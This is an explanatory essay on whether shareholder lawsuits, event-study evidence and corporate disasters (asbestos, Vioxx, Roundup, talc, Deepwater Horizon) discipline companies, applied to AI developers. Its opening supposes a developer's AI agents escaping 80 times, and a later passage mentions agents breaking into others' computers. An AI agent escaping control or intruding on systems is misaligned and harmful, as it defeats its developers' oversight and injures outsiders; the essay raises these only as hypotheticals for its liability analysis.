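A warning that something could happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. In 2018 Alphabet discovered that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let a shareholder lawsuit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A listed developer might face the same argument if it warned that its agents "could" escape when it knew they had already done so 80 times.

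Critics of these lawsuits, including the Columbia law professor John Coffee, call them circular because shareholders own the company that pays. If the careless company settles for $600 million, the settlement costs 60 cents for each of its one billion shares. People who bought during the lie receive $2 a share, for a net gain of $1.40, while everyone else loses 60 cents. A fund that bought 30 percent of its shares during the lie and the rest earlier breaks even before lawyers' fees.

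This is a strong objection to the lawsuits as a way to compensate investors. It is weaker as an objection to them as a deterrent, because deterrence depends on whether the managers who misled investors suffer. Those managers usually don't pay, because the company and its insurers cover the settlement. Coffee has argued for shifting the penalties from companies to the executives responsible. Even without that change, a manager whose statements led to a $600 million settlement might lose a bonus or a job.

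Shareholder lawsuits are also a poor way to uncover secrets. Since 1995, American law has generally prevented shareholders from demanding internal documents until a judge decides that their complaint is strong enough to proceed. So they need evidence of deception before they can search for more, and it often comes from a whistleblower, a journalist or a government investigation.

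## How share prices react to lawsuits, verdicts and recalls

Once a lawsuit or recall becomes public, investors no longer depend on what the company chose to disclose. Economists have used event studies to measure how investors respond. Much of this work concerns car makers, which face enough lawsuits and recalls to give researchers a usable sample.

### When a lawsuit first makes the news

Viscusi and Hersch (1990), in *The Market Response to Product Safety Litigation*, studied 29 product liability suits that the Wall Street Journal reported between 1970 and 1985. They also studied regulatory actions over dangerous products and events in the litigation over Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military sprayed in Vietnam. Share prices fell more when the report was the first on a case, when the article was long, and when the case involved bodily injury. Court decisions brought larger falls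 too, although the sample contained no trial verdicts. Each company lost less when a suit named several. Share prices also responded to good news, rising sharply after the final Agent Orange decision.

*The Effects of Product Liability Litigation on the Value of Firms* (Prince and Rubin, 2002) found that car and drug makers lost significant value when someone sued them, or earlier, when a news story appeared that later led to a suit. The losses were about equal to the maximum direct cost of the lawsuits. Investors either treated the companies as almost certain to lose or expected other costs as well, such as damage to reputation.

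That result has not held up well for car makers. Prince and Rubin had only 15 filings and 29 later events in that industry, from 1973 to 1995. In *Using the Event Study Methodology to Measure the Social Costs of Litigation*, Govindaraj, Lee and Tinkelman rechecked those data and collected 144 filings and 465 other events at six car makers from 1985 to 2000. Most reactions were too small to distinguish from chance, except in the most extreme cases. A few dramatic lawsuits could have produced most of the average reaction to Prince and Rubin's 15 filings. Govindaraj and colleagues think event studies may still be useful for unexpected lawsuits that could cost far more than a company has set aside.

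Lott and Karpoff (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, cast a wider net. They found 1,979 lawsuits seeking punitive damages from listed companies between 1985 and mid-1996, over matters including defective products, fraud and the treatment of employees. Daily share prices were available for 1,249 of them, and newspapers had covered 351. Lott and Karpoff measured abnormal returns over two days, the day of the first report and the day before it. The average was −0.45 percent, but it depended on what the first report was about:

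| First press report | Average abnormal return | Median fall in market value | Median award or settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit pending | −1.02% | $2.4 million | $1.7 million |
| Verdict against the company | −0.62% | $8.5 million | $6.9 million |
| Settlement | −2.43% (could be chance) | $1.9 million | $0.8 million |

Share prices fell by a smaller percentage at larger companies, so the 1 percent figure is a poor guide to what would happen to an AI developer worth $1.5 trillion. They also fell less in industries that plaintiffs often sue, at least on one of the two measures of exposure that Lott and Karpoff tried, which suggests that investors had already allowed for some lawsuits in those industries. Cases involving injury or death did not bring larger falls, contrary to what Viscusi and Hersch found, and neither did larger awards. Together, the factors Lott and Karpoff tested explained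 only about 5 percent of the differences between cases.

### When the jury decides

American car makers' share prices hardly reacted, on average, to product liability verdicts between 1985 and 1996, even though a verdict settles more than a filing does. *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts* (Garber and Adams, 1998) examined 64 verdicts that the companies lost and 116 that they won. The average abnormal return over two trading days from the announcement was +0.10 percent after a loss and −0.23 percent after a win. Both have the wrong sign, but they are so small that they are probably noise. Extending the window to three or four days made no difference.

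These companies were very large compared with the awards. The average award was $13.4 million in 1996 dollars, while the abnormal change in a company's value around a verdict had a standard deviation of $558 million. Averaging over 64 verdicts reduces the noise to about $70 million, roughly five times the average award. Even if investors had subtracted exactly $13.4 million each time, Garber and Adams could not have detected the drop.

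Share prices might react differently to big awards. Garber and Adams fitted a curve in which, between about $25 million and $75 million, each extra $1 million of damages cost shareholders about $20 million. But the curve depends almost entirely on the four awards above $50 million. Three of those came with large falls in share price, and the largest came with a rise. The great majority of awards were below $30 million, and Garber and Adams found no systematic pattern among them.

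The loss was also almost $250 million larger in the 10 cases (of 64) where the company had already told investors about similar pending suits. This difference could be chance too, but there is good reason to expect it, because a company may face dozens of claims over the same alleged defect. The first few trials then affect what it pays to settle the rest.

Car buyers hardly reacted either. In the month after a verdict, sales of the model involved were 1 to 2 percent below forecast, which is well within the forecasting error. Even the better forecasting method was typically off by more than 12 percent.

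Garber and Adams acknowledge that single verdicts rarely matter much in the industry they studied. They expect far larger effects in drug and chemical mass torts, where one trial can affect thousands of similar claims. Daniel Rubinfeld, an economist who commented on their study, added that companies and plaintiffs tend to settle the cases they can predict. The outcomes of cases that reach a jury may therefore depend on chance factors, such as who sat on the jury, that reveal little about the company's other liabilities.

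Lott and Karpoff's results suggest that verdicts can affect share prices substantially. When newspapers had already covered a case, a verdict against the company brought an average abnormal return of −1.36 percent, compared with −1.02 percent on first news of a pending suit. A company that suffered both average falls would take about 43 percent of its loss at the first report and the rest at the verdict, though this is only a rough guide because the averages come from different groups of cases. Investors therefore seem to price part of the cost early and the rest after the verdict. The studies don't support a general rule that first reports matter more than verdicts.

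In 188 of Lott and Karpoff's 351 cases, the first press report was of a verdict against the company, so anyone relying on newspapers would have learned of the lawsuit and the verdict at the same time.

### Recalls

A recall gives investors firmer information than a lawsuit, because the company or a regulator has already concluded that something is wrong with the product. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied drug recalls and 63 car recalls from 1975 to 1981. They found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recalls, about twelve times as much on one estimate. Competing companies also lost value.

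Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reexamined Jarrell and Peltzman's car data and found much less evidence of a loss. Later studies of other products agree with Jarrell and Peltzman that share prices fall after recalls, though not necessarily on how much. Davidson and Worrell (1992), in *The effect of product recall announcements on shareholder wealth*, found negative abnormal returns outside the car industry, with larger falls when the company had to replace the product or refund the price. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* covers 1,460 American recalls from 1990 to 2014 and also reports significant falls on announcement, but rivals' shares rose briefly.

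How a lawsuit or recall affects rivals matters for market discipline. Careful companies lose along with the careless one if investors think a recall exposes an industry-wide problem, but they gain if customers switch to them. It's unclear from the lawsuit studies which is more common. Prince and Rubin found that car makers lost value when a competitor was sued, while drug companies gained. Govindaraj and colleagues found that Japanese car makers lost value when a plaintiff sued an American one, and American car makers gained when the defendant was Japanese. They warn that these samples were small.

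Regulators can also make a defect harder for investors to ignore. In Japan, Takaoka (2006), in *Product Defects and the Value of the Firm in Japan*, found the most significant share-price reaction around the time that government ministries' requests for revisions took effect. Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, concluded that falls in share prices deter companies from selling defective cars only if regulators enforce the rules vigorously and a recall is very likely. Deterrence was also too weak in the case of DuPont's incinerator, since the company could expect to save money as long as its chance of being caught was low.

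### Climate and pollution lawsuits

Newer studies look at environmental cases, which are closer to the slow, widespread harms AI might cause. Dulak and Gnabo (2024), in *Climate Litigation and Financial Markets*, examined 77 climate lawsuits and 19 court decisions against companies in North America and Europe between 2005 and 2021. They found very limited share price reactions, and filings did not lower the prices of the companies sued or others in the same industry.

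In a Banque de France working paper, Dees, Hanoune and Wegner (2026) studied 48 disputes over pollution, biodiversity and damage to ecosystems, with 123 event dates at 22 large companies between 1996 and 2025. Share prices fell significantly after court decisions. In Europe they also fell as soon as someone filed a complaint, which Dees and colleagues attribute to investors there caring more about a company's environmental reputation.

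The study measured share price movements from five trading days before each event to five days after, a window long enough to add considerable noise. If a share's daily movements have a standard deviation of 2 percent, the standard deviation over eleven days is about 6.6 percent. Averaging over 123 events reduces this to 0.6 percent, so the average fall would have to exceed about 1 percent to stand out. The 123 events are not fully independent, because each company appears five or six times on average.

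The two papers probably disagree mainly because they studied different claims. Many climate lawsuits ask a court to accept a new legal theory, and an investor who thinks the theory will fail has no reason to sell. Courts have long awarded damages for ordinary pollution. AI lawsuits currently resemble the climate cases because nobody knows whether judges will treat a chatbot as a product or an unsafe test as a public nuisance.

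### Why a share can fall by more than the company pays

In every row of Lott and Karpoff's table, the median fall in market value is larger than the median award. For instance, shareholders lost a median of $2.4 million when a pending lawsuit was first reported, while the median award in those cases was $1.7 million. This is surprising because investors couldn't yet know that the company would lose.

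Lott and Karpoff attribute the difference to reputation: customers leave, or employees and suppliers ask for better terms. Suppose that before the verdict, investors had given each company a 50 percent chance of losing. Half of the cost would already have been in the share price, so a further fall of $8.5 million in market value on the day of the verdict implies a total cost of $17 million. The jury awarded $6.9 million, which leaves $10.1 million for everything else. For product liability suits, however, the same method gives a negative median reputational loss, which makes no sense. Lott and Karpoff call these figures rough.

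Part of the excess might reflect further liability rather than damage to reputation. If one verdict makes 50 other claims more expensive to settle, shareholders lose far more than that jury awarded.

Sam Peltzman, who also commented on the study by Garber and Adams, offers a third explanation. Most lawsuits end up costing little, but a very few destroy the company. If 99 of 100 newly filed lawsuits will cost $1 million each and one will cost $1 billion, the average cost is about $11 million. Investors who can't tell the lawsuits apart should take $11 million off the value of each company on the day of filing. Years later, a researcher would find that 99 companies had lost about eleven times what their lawsuits cost and that one had lost far too little, even though investors had made no mistake.

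Jarrell and Peltzman used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device made by A. H. Robins, as an example of shareholders losing more than a recall cost. Even a generous projection from almost ten years of the company's own cost figures could not explain the fall in Robins's share price. Soon after they published, mass litigation drove Robins into bankruptcy, so the original fall had been too small.

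Companies seem to lose little reputation when they harm outsiders, as Shapira and Zingales noted, so a developer whose chatbot injured its users might lose more business than one whose agents broke into somebody else's computers. Expected damages don't depend on whether the victim is a customer, provided the victim can sue. An event study measures these losses together, so a large fall in the share price doesn't show that liability caused it.

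### What a small fall could mean

A company's share price may barely move after a bad verdict because investors expected the verdict, because they ignored it, or because they correctly judged that it would cost the company very little. Garber and Adams's data help to separate these explanations because they include wins as well as losses. In the earlier example of a $10 billion case, the company's value fell by $4 billion after a loss and rose by $6 billion after a win. These changes add up to the full cost of losing, whatever odds investors had assumed. The car makers, however, lost an average of $47.5 million in value after a win and gained an average of $25.4 million after a loss, so the estimated cost of losing is −$73 million, give or take about $170 million. The true average cost is therefore unlikely to be much above $100 million, for companies worth tens of billions.

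So for ordinary car verdicts, the simplest explanation is that little was at stake. This calculation fails if investors could tell in advance which cases the company would lose, since share prices would then already reflect both wins and losses. That seems unlikely for cases close enough to reach a jury.

It is harder to tell whether investors price lawsuits that nobody has filed yet. The best evidence comes from 1995 and 1996, when Congress considered capping punitive damages. A cap would have helped both companies already facing suits for punitive damages and companies likely to face them later. Lott and Karpoff found that shares in companies already facing suits generally rose when a cap looked more likely. However, on the day of the largest reaction, these shares rose even though the House of Representatives had failed to override President Clinton's veto of the cap. Shares in companies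 from frequently sued industries did not, on the whole, react differently from other shares.

Peltzman takes this to mean that investors expected future punitive damages to be trivial, even in exposed industries. Investors may have been right, but the data also fit the possibility that they ignored lawsuits that did not exist yet. The difference is crucial for market discipline because a developer deciding how much to test a new model faces no lawsuit over it yet, so only the prospect of one can affect its share price.

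### Where the clock starts

When investors do react to legal news, they react quickly. Lott and Karpoff detected share price falls within two days, and Prince and Rubin found losses when the first relevant news story appeared, before anyone had filed a suit.

Event studies of lawsuits measure the share price reaction around the day someone filed the suit or a newspaper reported it, so they leave out the years between the harm and that date. They also leave out harms that never led to a lawsuit and lawsuits that never reached the press. Newspapers did not report 898 of the 1,249 cases for which Lott and Karpoff had share prices. Of the 64 verdicts against companies in Garber and Adams's study, the Wall Street Journal reported only five. Viscusi and Hersch drew all of their lawsuits from that newspaper, so their averages describe the most newsworthy cases.

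In May 1984, DuPont's managers decided to keep using PFOA, at a meeting where they could have chosen incineration. The class action over drinking water came in 2001. If DuPont's shares had fallen by exactly the right amount within two days of that filing, an event study would have shown an efficient market, even though the fall came seventeen years after the managers' decision.

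## Five disasters compared: when the shares fell and what the company did

For a handful of famous disasters, court records and journalists have revealed when the company first had reason to worry. These dates make it possible to measure the whole delay before investors reacted, including the years that event studies leave out.

Johns-Manville was the largest American maker of products containing asbestos, a fireproof mineral whose dust scars the lungs and causes cancer. Merck sold Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks. Monsanto made the weedkiller Roundup, and some scientists suspect that its active ingredient, glyphosate, causes cancer. The German company Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. Johnson & Johnson made its Baby Powder from talc, a mineral that often lies near asbestos in the ground. BP was drilling a well in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 when the Deepwater Horizon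 rig exploded, killing 11 people.

In this table, a heavy fall means a one-day drop of about 8 percent or more on news of the danger. The date given for Johns-Manville is that of its bankruptcy, the latest point at which shareholders could have recognized the danger.

| Company | First warning inside the company | Outsiders could have known | First heavy fall | Years from warning to fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
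| Johns-Manville | 1935 | 1964 | August 1982 at the latest | 47 |
| Merck | March 2000 | March 2000 | 30 September 2004 (−27%) | 4.5 |
| Monsanto, then Bayer | 1999 | March 2015 | 13 August 2018 (−10%) | 19 |
| Johnson & Johnson | 1971 | 1982 | 14 December 2018 (−10%) | 47 |
| BP | April 2010 | 20 April 2010 | 29 April 2010 (−8%) | 0.02 (nine days) |

The dates in the first column are the least certain. Monsanto's 1999 warning was a consultant's report that glyphosate might damage genes, but regulators in the US and Europe still consider the chemical unlikely to cause cancer. Johnson & Johnson denies that its powder ever contained asbestos. A company can also have honest reasons to doubt a warning, so a difference of a few years in these dates means little.

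### Asbestos

Henry Ward Johns, who founded one of the two companies that became Johns-Manville, died in 1898 of a lung disease that was probably asbestosis, according to the reference entry *Johns Manville Corporation*. By 1930 British studies had strongly suggested that asbestos dust caused lung disease. According to Calhoun and Hiller's *Coping with Insidious Injuries*, the company's executives kept the findings out of the industry's trade journal and paid for research on condition that they controlled its publication. In 1935 the company's general counsel wrote to the president of a rival: "Our interests are best served by having asbestosis receive the minimum of publicity."

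The industry said for years that it had not fully understood the danger until 1964. A plaintiff's lawyer found the executives' letters in 1977, and Multinational Monitor (1987) concludes from them that American companies knew of the danger by 1932.

Outsiders could have known the danger of asbestos from 1964, when the New York doctor Irving Selikoff published studies of insulation workers that left little room for doubt. Johns-Manville began putting health warnings on its products the same year. But even shareholders who sold immediately would have been too late to help most of the victims, because much of the heaviest exposure had happened in shipyards during the Second World War. Calhoun and Hiller point out that from the mid-1960s no change in the company's ordinary operations could have undone most of the damage it later had to pay for.

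Investors also had few legal claims to price until 1973, when a federal appeals court ruled that asbestos makers could be liable for failing to warn the workers who used their products. Lawyers filed 159 new suits against Johns-Manville in 1976 and 792 in 1978.

The financial weekly Barron's had reported most of this by early 1979. *Heat on Asbestos* (Vogel, 1979) reported 1,300 pending cases across the industry, which a leading lawyer in the field expected to double within a few years. But Johns-Manville's average settlement in 1978 was only $15,407. At that average, the pending cases would cost about $20 million, or $200 million if the average was per plaintiff, since a typical case had ten. The company had assets of $2.3 billion and could afford either amount. Its president told Vogel that it would survive unless courts began to hold it liable for punitive damages.

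A jury first did so in 1981. By August 1982 the company faced about 16,500 claims, with 500 more arriving each month, and each was costing it more than $40,000, according to Epstein's *Manville*. At that rate, the pending claims alone would cost about $660 million. Epstein puts the discounted cost of all expected claims at more than $2 billion, so roughly two-thirds of the liability came from people who had not yet sued. Before counting the claims, the company's net worth was just over $1 billion.

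The company then decided that accounting rules required it to record a reserve of $1.9 billion, which would have let lenders demand early repayment of $450 million of debt, according to Quimbee's *In re Johns-Manville Corp*. It filed for bankruptcy instead, although it had earned $60.3 million on sales of $2.2 billion the year before (Time's *Manville's Bold Maneuver* called the filing "mystifying"). The shares had been falling for some time, but a housing slump was hurting every maker of building materials, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to asbestos.

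The company's insurers had already reacted six years earlier, in 1976, by refusing to renew its policies, saying they could not estimate future claims well enough to set a price. Vogel reported the refusal, so investors knew about it too.

Epstein thinks nobody could have priced these claims in the 1940s, while the harm was happening. He looked for lawsuits from that decade that might have alerted an asbestos supplier and found three, only one of which concerned asbestos, and that one was against an employer. Doctors then also believed there was a safe level of dust. He argues that if the companies had foreseen the law of the 1970s, they would have faced fewer claims and paid them out of reserves set aside for them.

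The letters contradict part of this. A South Carolina judge who reviewed them described an effort in the 1930s to play down the danger "for fear of promotion of lawsuits", so the executives did worry about being sued. Epstein is more convincing on the size of the liability. An investor who had read every letter in 1945 would have had no reason to expect billions of dollars in claims from other companies' workers, under a legal theory that no court had yet accepted.

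Manville, as the company was now called, sold the last of its asbestos businesses by December 1985. It left bankruptcy in 1988 after giving most of its shares to a trust for victims, cutting the old shareholders' stake by as much as 98 percent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Manville pulling out of the asbestos quagmire*. It also promised the trust $75 million a year for 24 years, starting in 1991. These payments total $1.8 billion, but at a discount rate of 10 percent they were worth only about $560 million in 1988. The trust had run out of cash by 1990 and later cut its payments to a tenth of each claim's value.

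### The companies sued after Manville

Lawyers then turned to companies that still had money. *The Impact of Asbestos Liabilities on Workers in Bankrupt Firms* (Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag, 2002), a study that American insurers commissioned, reports that the number of defendants rose from 300 in 1983 to more than 6,000 by 2002. In many states a victim could collect the whole award from any one of the companies responsible. If two companies jointly owed $500,000 and one went bankrupt, the other could owe all of it, so each bankruptcy made the next more likely. The study counts 61 companies that went bankrupt over asbestos, more than half of them after 1997.

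Past asbestos costs were a poor guide to future ones. USG, a maker of wallboard, paid about $12 million a year over asbestos in 1981 and about the same in 1991. In 2001 it was on course to pay more than $275 million when it filed for bankruptcy, according to the magazine CFO. Its insurance had fallen from more than $800 million to less than $80 million. Counting sick people would not have helped an analyst much either. Claims against the Manville trust almost tripled between 1999 and 2001, to 91,000 a year, while the number of Americans developing mesothelioma, the cancer most closely tied to asbestos, held steady at about 2,000 a year. Most of the new claimants had no serious illness.

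The oil services company Halliburton inherited its asbestos claims when it bought Dresser in 1998. On 7 December 2001 it announced that a Baltimore jury had returned a $30 million verdict. Its shares fell 42 percent that day to $12, according to Oil and Gas Investor's *Asbestos Concerns Affect Halliburton Stock*.

The World Socialist Web Site (2001) reported that James Crandell, an analyst at Lehman Brothers, could not believe the reaction to rulings that might cost "several million dollars". Halliburton (2001) said that it expected insurance to pay most of any verdict. The company had about 434 million shares outstanding, so the fall took roughly $3.8 billion off its value, more than a hundred times the verdict. A year later Halliburton agreed to settle its asbestos claims for about $4 billion. Investors had come much closer to the eventual cost than Crandell, though with some luck, because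 Enron had collapsed that same week and shareholders everywhere were nervous about hidden debts.

Investors also had reason to distrust Halliburton. Its chief executive had told them on a conference call that there had been "no adverse developments at all" at one of the businesses behind its asbestos claims. Five weeks earlier, a Texas jury had returned a $130 million asbestos verdict, according to Jones of the Dallas Morning News. Shareholders sued, saying Halliburton had misled them from July 1999 until the day the shares fell. In 2015 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas let them sue as a group only over the drop of 7 December, and Halliburton settled for $100 million the next year.

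Halliburton's share price stayed volatile, rising 43 percent in one week of January 2002 after another call with investors, while the rating agency Moody's cut the company's debt rating by two levels over the asbestos claims against it (Los Angeles Times' *Halliburton Rejecting Asbestos Settlements*). In the same period, 3M's shares fell 5.5 percent in a day on asbestos fears. An analyst complained in Fox News' *Asbestos Concerns Batter Shares of 3M* that investors were punishing any company with a hint of exposure, and called it a "witch hunt".

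### The bill that lifted asbestos shares

By 2005 investors were following the politics of asbestos closely. Senator Arlen Specter was drafting a bill to replace the lawsuits with a $140 billion national fund, which would have cost many defendants much less. On 12 April, at a news conference about something else, he remarked that "we are very close to a deal", and asbestos defendants' shares surged within hours.

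Public Citizen's *As Retooled Asbestos Legislation Emerges* (2005) followed eight companies from the day before that remark until 17 June, by which time a Senate committee had approved the bill. Their shares rose an average of 22.8 percent, and their combined value rose by $2.2 billion, or 10.1 percent. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the bill, published the figures as evidence that it was too generous to the companies. The group did not adjust them for other news, but the New York market barely moved between the start of that year and June.

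The gain gives a rough idea of how much more likely investors thought the bill had become. Public Citizen estimated that the bill would cut seven asbestos companies' liabilities from $18 billion to $4.7 billion, a saving of $13.3 billion. If shareholders would have kept all of that, a gain of $2.2 billion means that investors put the bill's chance of passing about 17 percentage points higher than before. The true change was probably larger, because several of the companies were already bankrupt and their creditors would have taken part of the saving.

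Bankruptcy also explains why Owens Corning gained the most, at 65.6 percent. Its shares were worth something only if the claims against it turned out much smaller than expected, and the bill made that more likely.

Some people may have traded on private knowledge of the bill. Compliance Week's *Closing the Congressional Insider Trading Loophole* reports that the share prices and trading volumes of several asbestos companies jumped in the days before 16 November 2005, although the market was flat and no public news explained the rise. The bill died in the Senate in February 2006.

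So these investors cared a great deal about liability and reacted within hours to a politician's passing remark. But most of the asbestos exposure had happened decades before, so no asbestos company could become safer in response, and the rise in share prices in 2005 rewarded companies for lobbying.

### Vioxx

Merck's case is unusual because the first warning was public. In March 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients found four to five times as many heart attacks among people taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck announced the result and argued that naproxen must have been protecting the heart. Cardiologists published a sceptical analysis in 2001, and Merck added the finding to the drug's label in 2002. Sales of Vioxx continued at about $2.5 billion a year.

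On 30 September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide because a second trial, this time against a placebo, showed that it doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes after 18 months. The result ruled out the naproxen explanation. The shares fell 27 percent, from about $45 to $33, and Merck lost roughly $27 billion in market value.

Merck then fought the cases one by one rather than settle. In August 2005 the first jury awarded a Texas widow $253 million, and the shares fell almost 8 percent. An appeals court later threw out that verdict. Merck won most of the trials that came after the first. In November 2007 it settled about 27,000 lawsuits for $4.85 billion, and the shares rose slightly. It later paid $950 million to federal and state governments over its marketing and $830 million to shareholders who said it had misled them.

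Discounted to 2004 at 10 percent, those three payments were worth about $4.4 billion, a sixth of what shareholders lost on the first day. Lost sales would account for about $7.2 billion more if half of the $2.5 billion in annual sales was profit and those sales would have continued for another nine years. That leaves about $15 billion unexplained. Investors probably expected much larger damages, since analysts in the following year talked of a bill of $10 billion to $25 billion. Investors may also have worried about Merck's other drugs.

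This looks like an overreaction, and the recovery supports this view. By the day of the settlement, Merck's shares traded at about $55, a fifth above their price before the withdrawal, while the wider market had risen by 30 percent. But new products had helped the shares recover. Nobody in 2004 knew that Merck would win so often in court, so part of the fall may have been a reasonable response to the risk of much larger losses.

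The fall in Merck's shares looks much less excessive when compared with the harm. David Graham, an American drug safety official, estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. At $300,000 per case, a low value given how many patients died, even the smaller number comes to about $26 billion. Investors may have been wrong about how much the courts would make Merck pay but roughly right about the damage.

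For more than four years before that, investors worried too little. The figures from the first trial were public, and a careful investor could have given some probability to the simpler explanation, that Vioxx caused the heart attacks.

### Roundup

The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" in March 2015, and American gardeners and farm workers soon began to sue Monsanto. Bayer agreed to buy Monsanto in September 2016, knowing about the lawsuits, and completed the deal on 7 June 2018 for about $63 billion.

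Nine weeks later, on Friday 10 August, a San Francisco jury awarded a school groundskeeper $289 million. Bayer's shares fell about 10 percent on the Monday, and the company lost roughly $10 billion in market value. An appeals court eventually cut the award to $20.5 million, but thousands of similar claims were pending, and in June 2020 Bayer agreed to pay up to $10.9 billion to settle most of them. That was close to the market value lost on the first day of trading after the verdict, although Bayer later had to set aside several billion dollars more.

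Monsanto's former shareholders lost nothing, because Bayer had paid them $128 a share in cash, 44 percent more than the price before news of its interest. If Monsanto's managers should have warned customers in 1999, they never faced a fall in the share price for it, because Monsanto's shares no longer existed when Bayer's fell. Anyone who builds a risky AI company hoping to sell it to a larger one would be in the same position, unless the buyer examined the risk better than Bayer did.

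At Bayer's annual meeting in April 2019, about 55 percent of the votes went against approving the management board's conduct. No serving chief executive of one of Germany's largest listed companies had lost such a vote before. The vote was not binding, and Werner Baumann, the chief executive who had led the purchase of Monsanto, kept the job until 2023.

In July 2021 Bayer announced that it would take glyphosate out of the products it sold to American households, starting in 2023. It said that glyphosate was safe and that its only reason was to reduce the risk of lawsuits. More than 90 percent of recent claims came from home users, so Bayer could remove most of its legal exposure and still sell glyphosate to farmers, who bought most of it. Expected liability clearly changed the product, but if glyphosate does cause cancer, the change did not protect farm workers, who use far more of it than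 gardeners do.

Bayer has also argued that federal law overrides state claims over a missing cancer warning, because the US Environmental Protection Agency approved the label without one. The Supreme Court declined to hear that argument in 2022. In December 2025 the Trump administration urged the Court to hear it, and Bayer's shares rose by more than 10 percent. In January 2026 the Court agreed to hear Bayer's appeal against a Missouri verdict of $1.25 million. A month later Bayer proposed a class settlement of current and future claims for up to $7.25 billion, payable over as long as 21 years.

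### Baby Powder

On 14 December 2018, Reuters reported that Johnson & Johnson's talc had sometimes tested positive for small amounts of asbestos between 1971 and the early 2000s, and that the company had not told regulators or the public. The company's shares fell 10 percent, cutting its value by about $40 billion.

The lawsuits themselves were old news. Researchers had linked talc to ovarian cancer in 1982, a jury had found the company negligent in 2013, and in July 2018 a St Louis jury had awarded 22 women $4.69 billion. The shares had hardly moved after that verdict. Investors seem to have expected appeals courts to cut it, as one later did, to $2.1 billion. The Reuters report affected the value of every claim at once, because it suggested that future juries would see evidence that the company had known. (Some of the documents had already appeared in court, so an investor who sat through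 the trials could have read them sooner.)

Johnson & Johnson stopped selling talc-based Baby Powder in the United States and Canada in May 2020, citing falling demand and what it called misinformation about the product's safety. It switched to cornstarch worldwide in 2023. The change cost the company little, because cornstarch versions had been on sale for decades and the powder made up about half a percent of its American consumer health sales.

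Its legal response was far more ambitious. In October 2021 it used a manoeuvre called the Texas two-step, which *Designing Designer Bankruptcy* explains. Texas law lets a company split itself in two and divide its assets and liabilities as it likes. One new company takes the business, and the other takes the lawsuits along with a promise that the first will pay whatever a bankruptcy court decides the victims are owed. Only the company with the lawsuits then files for bankruptcy. Unlike Manville's business, this one never has to submit to a bankruptcy judge, and its shareholders keep their shares.

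It failed three times:

- In January 2023 an appeals court ordered the dismissal of the first bankruptcy. The parent's promise was worth about $61.5 billion, so the new subsidiary was not in financial distress.
- The subsidiary filed again in April 2023 with an offer of $8.9 billion over 25 years, and the shares rose by more than 4 percent. A judge dismissed that case in July.
- A different subsidiary filed in Texas in September 2024. A judge rejected its plan on 31 March 2025, and the shares fell more than 7 percent the next day, or about $30 billion.

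The last fall in market value was more than three times what the plan would have paid the victims. Investors evidently either expected more than 60,000 claims in ordinary courts to cost far more than the plan or disliked the uncertainty. The company has paid about $2.5 billion to the St Louis plaintiffs, including interest, and $700 million to the states, but the total cost of talc is not yet known.

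### Deepwater Horizon

The rig exploded on the evening of 20 April 2010, and the disaster was public by the next morning, unlike illnesses that stay hidden for decades. BP's shares still took nine days to fall heavily. They drifted at first, while officials thought that little or no oil was leaking. On 28 April the government raised its estimate to 5,000 barrels a day, less than a tenth of the true rate, and the shares fell about 8 percent in New York the next day.

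By 25 June the shares had dropped from $60.48 to about $27, and BP had lost roughly $105 billion of its $190 billion value. Engineers stopped the leak in July, and the shares ended the year at about $44, which left the loss at some $51 billion. BP eventually put the cost of the spill at about $62 billion before tax and $44 billion after it. At its lowest, the price implied a loss more than twice as large as the final bill, while the price at the end of the year was fairly close, eight months after the accident and long before the courts had ruled. (Oil prices and the wider market rose in the second half of 2010, so the match is partly luck.)

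Investors can react even faster when it is obvious that only a few companies could be responsible for a disaster. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* (Frederick, Blose and colleagues, 1996) found significant negative abnormal returns for NASA's contractors on the day the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986. Shares in Morton Thiokol, which had made the booster rockets, fell about 12 percent that day, far more than those of the other main contractors. The presidential commission took more than four months to confirm that a seal in one of the company's boosters had failed.

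BP changed quickly as well. In June 2010, under pressure from the White House, it suspended its dividend and promised $20 billion for a compensation fund. It replaced its chief executive, Tony Hayward, on 1 October. It also set up a safety division with the power to intervene in any operation, and tied fourth-quarter bonuses entirely to safety.

But investors were reacting quickly to an accident, and there had been signs of the danger beforehand. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and an independent panel reported in 2007 that the company's safety problems were not confined to that site. If investors discounted BP's shares for this record, the discount did not stop the company from cutting corners on the well.

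### From the fall to the change

| Company | Change to the product or operation | Time after the first heavy fall |
|---|---|---|
| Johns-Manville | Left the asbestos business by December 1985 | 3 years 4 months |
| Merck | Withdrew Vioxx, September 2004 | None: the withdrawal caused the fall |
| Bayer | Took glyphosate out of US home products from 2023 | More than 4 years |
| Johnson & Johnson | Stopped selling talc powder in the US and Canada, May 2020 | 1 year 5 months |
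| BP | New safety division, September 2010 | 5 months |

BP moved fastest, probably because it was still drilling wells and safer ones would protect it from the cost of another accident. For the companies with old products, most of the legal exposure already existed, and a better product would only have reduced claims that were still years away, so they had more to gain from lawyers. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy three years before it got out of asbestos, and Johnson & Johnson's bankruptcies could have saved it far more than switching to cornstarch.

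Merck's withdrawal is the hardest to credit to the share price. The company withdrew its $2.5 billion product within about a week of learning the results of the second trial, before investors knew them. Fear of future lawsuits may have played a part, since selling the drug after such a result would have been very hard to defend in court. If so, expected liability influenced managers directly, not through the share price. DuPont's managers had the same kind of information about PFOA in 1984 and kept using it, but their evidence was weaker and the lawsuits were much further off.

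### Disasters that never became famous

This comparison includes only companies where something went badly wrong and large sums of money changed hands, so it is a poor guide to how investors usually behave.

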